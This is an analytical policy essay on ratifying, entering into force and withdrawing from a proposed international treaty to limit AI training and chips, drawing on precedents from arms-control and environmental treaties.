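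David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman examined the treaties that the Senate considered between 1947 and 2000. They found that senators were more likely to attach reservations to treaties on security and sovereignty, both of which an AI treaty would involve. They also found that reservations depended partly on the views of the senators whose votes were needed to reach two-thirds. The study leaves out treaties that presidents didn't submit because they expected to lose.

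Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson compared how long governments took to ratify more than 2,000 bilateral investment treaties. Ratification tended to take longer where a legislature or other institutions constrained the executive. This supports the expectation that China would approve an AI treaty faster than the United States. However, investment treaties are much less contentious than disarmament treaties, so the study is weak evidence of how long the delay would be.

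Presidents sometimes have to promise senators funding for other programs in return for approving a treaty. To win approval of New START in 2010, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz call such costs a "ratification premium". Senators might demand something similar for an AI treaty, such as more money for military uses of existing models.

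Delay would be especially harmful to a treaty with a fixed compute cap. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention 4.3 years after signing it. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, an AI cap would become about 110 times (3^4.3) looser over the same period. Negotiators would have to set the cap for the year they expected the treaty to take effect, or schedule cuts to it starting from the date of signature.

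### Which duties need new law

The MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for registering and moving chips would leave little time to legislate. Congress took about 540 days after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force just to pass the implementing law. To meet the MIRI draft's deadline, a government would need to have its statute ready before it ratified, as Britain did with its Chemical Weapons Act of 1996.

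Scher and colleagues point to several American laws that already restrict sensitive technology, but these laws cover only part of the draft.

| Duty in the MIRI draft | What American law already offers | What Congress would probably have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training (Article IV) | No general licence for training AI | A ban, a permit system and penalties |
| Registering and moving chips (Article V) | Power to take private property for public use, with compensation | Compulsory reporting and a relocation programme |
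| Tracking chip production and sales (Article VI) | Controls on exports | Controls on domestic production and sales |
| Restricting research (Articles VIII and IX) | Export rules on sharing technology with foreigners, and secrecy orders on patents | New offences and an agency to explain and enforce the rules |
| Protecting whistleblowers (Article X) | Protection in particular industries and for some officials | Wider protection, limits on confidentiality contracts and new asylum rules |

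Article IX requires parties to pass or amend laws so that they can punish forbidden research. Congress would also have to fund the technical body, because it controls federal spending.

If the Senate repeated Condition 6, the American member of the council could not properly agree to an amendment to the AI treaty's main text until the Senate approved it. Thirty-four senators could therefore block any such amendment for every country.

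### Constitutional obstacles in the United States

A treaty can't authorize what the Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), and Condition 12 of the chemical weapons resolution repeats it. The MIRI draft would probably face challenges over searches, property, speech and the role of foreign inspectors.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches. The draft permits a challenge inspection on "credible information" and requires access within 24 hours. A judge can issue a warrant that fast, but under a rule like Condition 28 the judge would need probable cause and a precise description of the place to search. An intelligence agency might have good evidence of a hidden data centre but refuse to reveal its source to a court. The treaty could require governments to set up a secret warrant procedure, like the one the United States already has for surveillance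 of foreign agents.

The US government can take private property, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to compensate the owners. Scher and colleagues suggest using this power to centralize chips. At 2025 prices, buying 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3.1 billion. Most owners wouldn't have to sell, because the draft lets large data centres stay in private hands and lets small owners use relocated chips remotely. A ban on large training runs would also leave the chips with other valuable uses, so a court might well treat it as regulation that requires no compensation.

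Other parts of the draft are closer to a taking. Inspectors could order an owner to switch off chips indefinitely if they couldn't verify how the chips were being used. Constant physical access by inspectors could also lead to takings claims. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that giving union organizers a right to enter farms was a taking, though it said many ordinary government inspections are not. These claims would make the treaty more expensive but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

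Speech is a more serious obstacle, because the government can't remedy a First Amendment violation just by paying compensation. Article VIII forbids parties to assist prohibited research by "teaching" or "publishing". American courts are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Scher and colleagues cite the old export controls on encryption as a precedent for their research restrictions. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to encryption export rules, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

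The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, because of the danger to national security. But that law concerned work with named foreign groups, whereas Article VIII could stop an American professor from teaching American students. The treaty would be easier to defend if it mainly banned running the experiments and withheld funding, and restricted publication only for a short list of especially dangerous methods. But this would let more knowledge spread, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

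An American company that needed a Chinese inspector's approval for a training run would surely object that Congress can't give a foreign official a veto over the company's business. The Constitution sets rules for appointing officials who exercise significant federal power, and a foreign inspector would not meet them. The government could reply that the inspector's authority comes from the treaty and not from federal law. A safer clause would have an American regulator issue or refuse the permit, and would oblige the United States to refuse it whenever the Chinese inspector objected.

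## Entry into force and states that stay outside

An entry-into-force clause sets how many states, and sometimes which ones, must ratify a treaty before it binds any of them. It reassures governments that ratify early, because they take on no duties until enough others have joined. But it can let a single state prevent the treaty from ever taking effect.

### Counting states, naming them or measuring their share

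Most entry-into-force clauses require a certain number of states to ratify the treaty. Others name states that must ratify, or require the members to account for a certain share of the activity that the treaty regulates.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Time from adoption or signature |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | 50 states | 3.5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 65 states, and at least two years after opening for signature | 4.3 years |
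| NPT (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1.7 years |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | 1.3 years |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7.2 years |
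| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 11 months |

Requiring a set number of ratifications is a simple rule, but it doesn't account for how much each state matters. The nuclear ban treaty reached fifty ratifications without one from a nuclear-armed state. Requiring ratification by named states avoids this problem but gives each of them a veto over entry into force. The NPT named only three states, and all of them wanted the treaty.

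A threshold based on share of emissions can also create a veto, sometimes by accident. Kyoto needed ratification by industrial countries that together produced 55 per cent of the group's base-year emissions. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent and Russia 17.4 per cent. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrial countries could not reach the threshold without Russia, because the others had only 46.5 per cent. The European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2004, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. The Paris formula gave no country such a veto. Even without both China and the United States, the other countries had about 62 per cent of the emissions counted.

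Governments bargain over how many ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. In the UN talks on a plastics treaty, Saudi Arabia proposed, in a text published by UNEP, that the treaty start ninety days after the 97th ratification. The UN has 193 members, so 97 is the smallest possible majority. The global treaties on mercury and on long-lasting organic pollutants each needed 50. Requiring 97 ratifications instead of 50 would reduce the number of UN members that must stay out to block the plastics treaty from 144 to 97.

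The higher number is defensible, since a treaty on a product that everyone trades works badly with half the world outside it. But Saudi Arabia exports oil, the raw material for most plastic, and the rest of its proposal would also slow the treaty down. If negotiators cannot agree on an amendment by consensus, the "last resort" in the Saudi text is consensus among the parties present and voting. Every party would then have to ratify the amendment before it took effect for any of them.

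### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but its Article XIV has kept it out of force for thirty years. Under that article, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT*, 2026). According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these states had nuclear power or research reactors and were members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where diplomats negotiated the treaty.

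The list was meant to cover every country that might be able to build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to a clause that put pressure on it to join, and in August 1996 it blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

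President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature. The Senate voted on it on 13 October 1999, after only a few days of hearings and debate. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests or that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Once defeat looked certain, Clinton asked for a postponement. 62 senators signed a letter supporting delay, but a few opponents insisted on the vote. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority but got 48 votes in favor and 51 against. The Senate could still approve it later, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, but the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification.

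Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in June 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of states whose ratification is still needed for entry into force from eight to nine. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* attributes the revocation to a wish to match the American position. The treaty did not prevent this, so a state can revoke its ratification while waiting for others to ratify, even after 23 years.

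In July 2026 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, including 35 of the 44 required for entry into force, according to its preparatory organization, the CTBTO (2026). Of the nine remaining required states, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This would remove the fear of going first, but the treaty would still need ratification by the other six states.

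Article XIV provides for conferences at which ratifying states can look for ways to speed up entry into force. These states have met roughly every two years since 1999. They can urge the remaining states to ratify, but they can't waive the requirement that they do so. A 2025 statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states that had yet to join.

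### Monitoring before the treaty starts

The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began building its monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Over 90 per cent of the system's 337 facilities are running, and the CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. The system's instruments record shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Signatories receive the location, time, depth and size of a suspected test within hours. The system has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

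Russia stayed in the system after it revoked its ratification. It hosts 32 of the facilities, and the last passed certification in December 2023, a month after the revocation. Floyd told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that Russia still runs its stations and sends the data to Vienna.

Countries conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996 and have tested on only ten occasions since. The CTBTO credits the treaty with creating a norm against testing. The treaty probably helped, but it can't be the only cause, because the five original nuclear powers had all stopped testing before it opened for signature, the Soviet Union in October 1990.

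States cannot yet request on-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because only parties can request them and the treaty is not in force. In late 2025 Trump accused Russia and China of nuclear testing, which both deny, and said that he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask for inspectors to visit the suspected sites. The 2026 inspection exercise in Namibia involved about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, but it took place at a site where no nuclear test had been conducted.

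The signatories of an AI treaty could also set up a preparatory body to train inspectors and test equipment while legislatures debated ratification. But it would achieve less than the CTBTO has, because stations in other countries can record the shock waves from a nuclear explosion, whereas a training run produces no comparable signal. Inspectors need access to the data centre to know what its chips are doing.

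### An entry-into-force clause for AI

The MIRI draft still needs an entry-into-force clause, because its deadlines for registering chips and holding the first review conference both run from entry into force.

A share of the world's AI computing power would be an obvious formula. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. That leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so these figures are rough. With them, the possible vetoes are:

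| Required share | Whose ratification is essential |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | No single country's |
| Above 25%, up to 85% | The United States' |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | The United States' and China's |
| Above 90% | Both, and at least some other countries' |

A treaty that required 80 per cent could therefore start without China if the United States and half of the remaining capacity joined. American companies would then have to stop large training runs while Chinese ones could continue. A threshold of 86 per cent would require both countries, and each could refuse to ratify until it got something in return.

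The shares are also uncertain enough to cause disputes close to a boundary. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. If China's true share were 20 per cent and America's 70, the boundary for a Chinese veto would fall from 85 to 80 per cent. A country could also build data centres to increase its share. The ozone and climate treaties avoided such disputes by using figures for a fixed year, and an AI treaty could list agreed shares in an annex.

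The MIRI draft could more simply name the two countries: "This Agreement shall enter into force thirty days after the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have both deposited instruments of ratification." The draft already gives them the only seats on its council, so it couldn't operate without either. Naming more countries would bring in other important states from the beginning, but any of them could then block entry into force by staying out, as India has with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A framework convention, which needs wide membership more than it needs any one state, could enter into force after a set number of ratifications.

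### Why states stay out

A state may stay out of a treaty that it thinks is good for the world, because it can enjoy the benefits while others pay. Economists call this free riding. In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett analysed which environmental treaties could survive it. In a simple version of his model, each participating state pays a cost *c* and gives a benefit *b* to every state, including itself. With *k* participants, the payoffs are:

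participant: *kb* − *c*

outsider: *kb*

Suppose there are 100 states, *b* is 1 and *c* is 2.5. A state acting alone would lose 1.5, so none would. If all 100 took part, each would gain 97.5. But states would leave a treaty of that size, because each one that left would save 2.5 and lose only 1.

The stable treaty has three members, and each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by continuing, so they would stop too and the state that left would get nothing. Each member therefore stays. A treaty with four members is unstable because one can leave and get 3 while the other three continue, compared with 1.5 if it stays. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number that is at least *c*/*b*. The three members produce a total gain of 292.5 for the world, 3 per cent of the 9,750 that full participation would produce.

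An entry-into-force clause that requires all 100 states to join would deter refusal if states believed the others would keep to it, since any state that refused would bring the treaty down and get zero instead of 97.5. That is hard to believe, because the other 99 could each still get 96.5 by going ahead without the state that refused, so they would have every reason to rewrite the clause. A state that expected this could refuse and wait.

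The model assumes that all states are alike and that free riders suffer no penalty. The first assumption doesn't fit advanced AI, because a few countries have most of the chips. If only three states mattered, the same numbers would give a stable treaty that included all of them. Free riding by the other 97 would do little harm as long as they couldn't build the dangerous systems. The model therefore gives some support for starting with a small group, though it doesn't show that the United States and China would think the benefits outweigh the burdens.

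### When fear of catastrophe helps

Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, tested in 2012 whether the threat of catastrophe would make people cooperate. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges, then decided how many chips to contribute.

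When the threshold is known, even a selfish player has reason to cooperate. If the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth player can give 15 more at a cost of €6, which brings the group to the threshold of 150 and saves that player €15. Most groups contributed enough, both when the size of the loss was known and when it was uncertain, between €10 and €20.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and cooperation collapsed. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This is worth 15 cents to the contributor, who also gets the usual 5 cents, so nobody wants to pay €1 for the chip. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group would do best to contribute everything. The students still set high targets and made pledges, but they gave much less. In a follow-up published in 2014,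 groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range of possible thresholds was narrow.

The players were students with small sums at stake, and governments can punish one another in ways the students could not. Still, the result is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP gives governments a clear rule to follow, but they still don't know where the danger begins. A government that thinks the danger begins at 10^28 FLOP has little selfish reason to stop at 10^24.

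AI also differs from the game in a way that could make cooperation easier. The students' contributions added up, so each could hope that others would fill the gap. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, a government that builds one destroys itself along with the rest. Suppose it values winning the race at 1 and a catastrophe at −9, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*. The expected value of building is:

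(1 − *p*) × 1 − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p*

Building looks attractive only if the risk, *p*, is below 10 per cent. Two governments that both put the risk at 20 per cent would have good reason to stop together. If one put it at 5 per cent instead, it would keep building, and the other might decide that stopping would no longer protect it. So fear makes a treaty easier to agree only if the important governments share it and each trusts the others to stop. An agreed scientific assessment of the risk might therefore help an AI treaty as much as a well-designed entry-into-force clause.

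### Denying trade to outsiders

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can't impose duties on an outside state without its consent. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. But the parties to a treaty can usually choose whom they trade with.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required parties to stop importing CFCs and the other controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990. The parties later banned exports to non-parties, starting in 1993. They also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't practical. A non-party could escape the bans by showing that it was obeying the protocol's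 limits.

In Barrett's model, a trade ban can make joining a treaty worthwhile. Suppose an outsider loses 0.05 for every member that stops trading with it, and the members lose nothing. A state that joins *k* existing members gives up 2.5 and gains 1 from its own effort plus 0.05*k* in restored trade. Joining is worthwhile once there are more than 30 members, and each new member then increases the gain for the states still outside. If the ban hurts members as much as outsiders, joining becomes worthwhile only at 65 members. A treaty that enters into force with too few members may therefore never gain enough for its trade ban to work. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by requiring states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption to join before it entered into force.

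The ban seems to have worked. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, and fear of losing those markets appears to have been a major reason. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, so the parties rarely had to apply the ban. Countries also had other incentives to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to a fund that would pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Companies had also developed substitutes, which made joining cheaper. No government has challenged the ban at the WTO.

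The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. From April 2000 its parties had to stop trading one class of chemicals with non-parties, and American manufacturers warned the Senate in 1997 that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. Nuclear suppliers have been less consistent. For years they refused most nuclear trade with India because it was outside the NPT and didn't accept inspection of all its facilities, but in 2008, with strong American support, they made an exception for India. Its case shows that a ban is hard to maintain against a country with a large market and powerful supporters.

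### Chips for members only

Scher and colleagues make access to chips the main reward for joining their agreement. Under Article VI, parties would by default refuse any sale of AI chips, or of the equipment to make them, to non-parties. Even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, the kind found in many cars and wireless devices, could go to a non-party only if the technical body authorized and tracked the sale. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally go ahead.

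This could put real pressure on most countries, since very few can make advanced chips. The pressure would grow because AI chips usually last only a few years. China would feel much less pressure because it is building its own supply chain. This is another reason to make China's ratification a condition of entry into force.

The draft deliberately leaves a large gap. A company in a non-party could still rent chips in a member state over the internet, or use AI services that run there. This is fairly safe, because inspectors would monitor those chips, and it lets people in poorer countries keep using AI. But it weakens the reason to join. A country could avoid inspections and research bans, rent the computing power it needed, and benefit from a halt while other countries accepted the restrictions. Scher and colleagues mention that parties could ban remote access as well. That would give countries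 a stronger reason to join, but hospitals and small businesses would lose access because of their governments' decisions.

Joining doesn't guarantee a country access to chip-making equipment. The council must unanimously approve each transfer, even between parties, after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or later withdraw from the agreement. India could accept every restriction in the agreement, and China could still veto the machines for a new Indian factory. A country that hopes to make its own chips might reasonably want a firmer promise of access before it signs.

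### Taiwan

The hardest case is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. China claims the island as its territory and would not accept it as a separate party. If the agreement treated Taiwan as a non-party, Article VI would create a presumption against selling TSMC the Dutch machines it depends on, and Article I would deny the company the right to operate its factories. Treating Taiwan as part of China would make China responsible for regulating TSMC, which neither Taiwan nor the United States would accept.

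The articles don't resolve Taiwan's status. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement. They cite as precedent the three-way agreement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities with American participation. They mistakenly describe Taiwan as following the NPT without having signed it. The government in Taipei signed in 1968 and ratified in 1970, a year before it lost China's seat at the UN.

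The nuclear precedent is still useful, but inspections were only part of what stopped Taiwan's weapons program. Taiwan worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon in the 1970s and 1980s. It stopped after a senior nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States in 1988 and the United States forced it to close a research reactor, which Taiwan could hardly refuse because it depended on American protection. The United States would have similar influence over TSMC, but China would want its own assurance and might not trust an arrangement that relied on the United States.

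Some other organizations let Taiwan take part without calling it a state. It belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory" and to a Pacific tuna commission as a "fishing entity". The AI agreement could create a similar category for territories that make advanced chips. These territories would undergo the same inspections as parties and have a guaranteed right to buy equipment. Without that guarantee, China could use its council veto to stop TSMC from replacing its machines.

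## Withdrawal and expiry

Most treaties let their parties withdraw. The terms of withdrawal matter especially for catastrophic risk, because a state that withdraws may be able to do what the treaty prohibits before the other parties can respond.

### The general rules

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party can withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if every other party agrees. It normally has to withdraw from the whole treaty, not just one clause (Article 44). The treaty continues among the remaining parties, even if there are fewer than it needed to enter into force (Article 55).

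Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions are hard to meet. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. In 1997 Hungary failed to persuade the International Court of Justice that the fall of communism and new environmental knowledge justified ending a 1977 treaty on Danube dams. A government that wanted to leave an AI ban because researchers had solved alignment would probably fail too, since the parties would have foreseen that possibility.

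Most drafters include an exit clause. In arms control treaties, it usually lets a party leave "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing state makes that judgement itself. Many clauses also require it to state its reasons and give a period of notice, so that other governments have time to respond. A state can revoke its notice before it takes effect (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 68).

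| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Reasons required | Notice | Special rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Extraordinary events | Yes | 3 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Extraordinary events | Yes | 90 days | Other international rules against chemical weapons still apply |
| Landmine ban | Any | Yes | 6 months | No exit during armed conflict |
| INF Treaty | Extraordinary events | Yes | 6 months | None |
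| New START | Extraordinary events | Yes | 3 months | Expires after ten years, or fifteen if extended |
| MIRI draft | Extraordinary events | No | 12 months | The state must give up or disable its AI chips |

Withdrawal ends a state's duty to perform the treaty in future, but under Article 70 it doesn't cancel obligations that have already arisen. The state therefore remains responsible for earlier breaches.

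### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. Inspectors soon suspected that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them a special inspection and on 12 March 1993 gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and bias at the IAEA. Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice, so the exit was due to take effect on 12 June. The UN Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and American diplomats met its officials in New York. On 11 June, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal.

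The notice period had given diplomats time to negotiate. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

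Many lawyers reject this argument because Article X does not provide for pausing the notice period. If the 1993 suspension amounted to taking back the notice, North Korea had to give notice again and could not have left before April 2003. Others think it never validly left, because it was already violating the treaty or because its stated reasons were inadequate. The NPT's members have never settled the question. At their 2003 meeting, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself to spare them a decision on whether it was still a member.

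The legal dispute made little practical difference. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after it announced its withdrawal for the second time. The Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, but Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop the programme.

North Korea's exit also revealed a gap in the inspection system. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the NPT. A state can therefore build a nuclear industry under inspection, leave the treaty, and keep its plants without further inspection.

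### The landmine ban

Five of Russia's neighbours have left the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty still has 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

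All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the ban. Lithuania's foreign minister called "Putin's Russia" the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe, The Brussels Times reported in *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*. At least 22 other members expressed deep concern but had no legal way to stop the withdrawals.

Under Article 20 of the landmine ban, if a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the conflict is over. Ukraine therefore can't leave while it is fighting Russia, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. A Landmine Monitor editor quoted by UN News (2025) disputes its right to do so. Under the Vienna Convention, suspension normally requires either a clause that permits it, which the landmine ban lacks, or the consent of all parties. Ukraine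 could try to rely on Article 62 of the Convention, which covers suspension as well as withdrawal, but the negotiators of the ban plainly foresaw war, and the ban applies "under any circumstances".

The rule keeps a state in the treaty when it most wants to use mines, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. All five countries left in peacetime. If an AI treaty barred exit during an international crisis, its members might leave at the first sign of one.

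### The INF Treaty and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It had no expiry date, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. After accusing Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned, so it had clearly prepared during the notice period. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped the promise in August 2025. Scher and colleagues describe this as Russia ceasing to abide by the treaty, though the treaty had ended six years earlier.

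New START ended without either side withdrawing. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries extended it for five years in 2021, the longest extension it allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia also halted the required data exchanges in 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). By the end, each side mostly had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's claim to be observing the limits.

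No agreed limits have replaced those in New START. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump was noncommittal and wanted a treaty that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

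On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and listed no steps towards limiting their arsenals. However, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that a statement Xi released before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

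An expiry date makes a strict treaty easier to accept, because no government has to bind its successors forever. But as the date approaches, each side has more reason to prepare for the treaty's end. Governments can also start with a fixed term and remove it later, as the parties to the NPT did in 1995 when they extended its original 25-year term indefinitely.

### How often states leave

In the best-known count of treaty withdrawals, law professor Laurence Helfer found 1,546 across 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year. The data are now more than twenty years old and exclude two-party treaties such as the INF Treaty. They also include some withdrawals that happened only because a state had joined a replacement agreement. Because agreements differ in membership and age, the total doesn't show how likely a particular party is to leave in a particular year.

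Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. A state was more likely to leave if others had already left, especially if a leading member had. This is worrying for an agreement led by two countries.

A treaty that one departure could defeat may not last, even if exits are rare on average. If each of 190 parties has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves within twenty years is 1 − 0.999^3800, or about 98 per cent. If only two of the parties could defeat the treaty by leaving, the chance that at least one of them leaves in that time is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4 per cent.

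But 0.1 per cent is probably too low for a great power. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights, in 2020. If the United States and China each had a 3 per cent chance of leaving per year, there would be about a 70 per cent chance of at least one leaving within twenty years.

American presidents made all three of those exits without a vote in Congress. Domestic law can make this harder. A 2023 statute forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, though a president might challenge the law in court.

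### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has no expiry date and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. During that year, the departing state must cooperate with measures to ensure that it will be unable to build, train or run superintelligence or any system above the draft's limits. It must place every cluster larger than sixteen H100s and its advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the council, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the exit clauses they could readily find in older treaties.

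A country that withdrew would lose the data centres that run its ordinary AI services as well as those that could train a dangerous model. The loss would be the same whether its government left because it thought the inspections unfair or because it wanted to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to give notice, because it could keep its chips by cheating or by ignoring the agreement.

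Article XV also has no rule for a state that gives notice and then fails to surrender its chips. If the state's membership still ended after twelve months, it would have an incentive to stall. The draft could delay the withdrawal until the technical body certified that the surrender was complete, much as the landmine ban delays the withdrawal of a state at war until the war ends. However, either member of the council could block that certification, so the United States might need China's permission to leave.

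A notice period is useful only if inspectors keep control of the chips until it ends. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's absolute limit on training compute in about 28 hours, so a departing state that expelled inspectors from one large data centre could break the limit the next day. A safer clause would require the state to switch off its largest clusters when it gave notice and remove them during the year-long notice period.

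Nobody could reliably enforce any of this against the United States or China. A departing council member would keep its veto during the notice period, so it could block a finding that it was failing to cooperate. Both countries can also veto action by the UN Security Council, and both have nuclear weapons. Other states could refuse to sell them chips and machines, which would hurt the United States more than China because it depends on Taiwan's factories. In practice, each would be restrained mainly by the other, and if one left, the other might well leave too.

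The draft has no rule for the council after such a departure. If the United States left before any other country had gained a seat, China would be the council's only member. The agreement would continue for the remaining parties, and China could apparently amend it alone. A clause suspending the power to amend until the parties chose a new council would prevent this.

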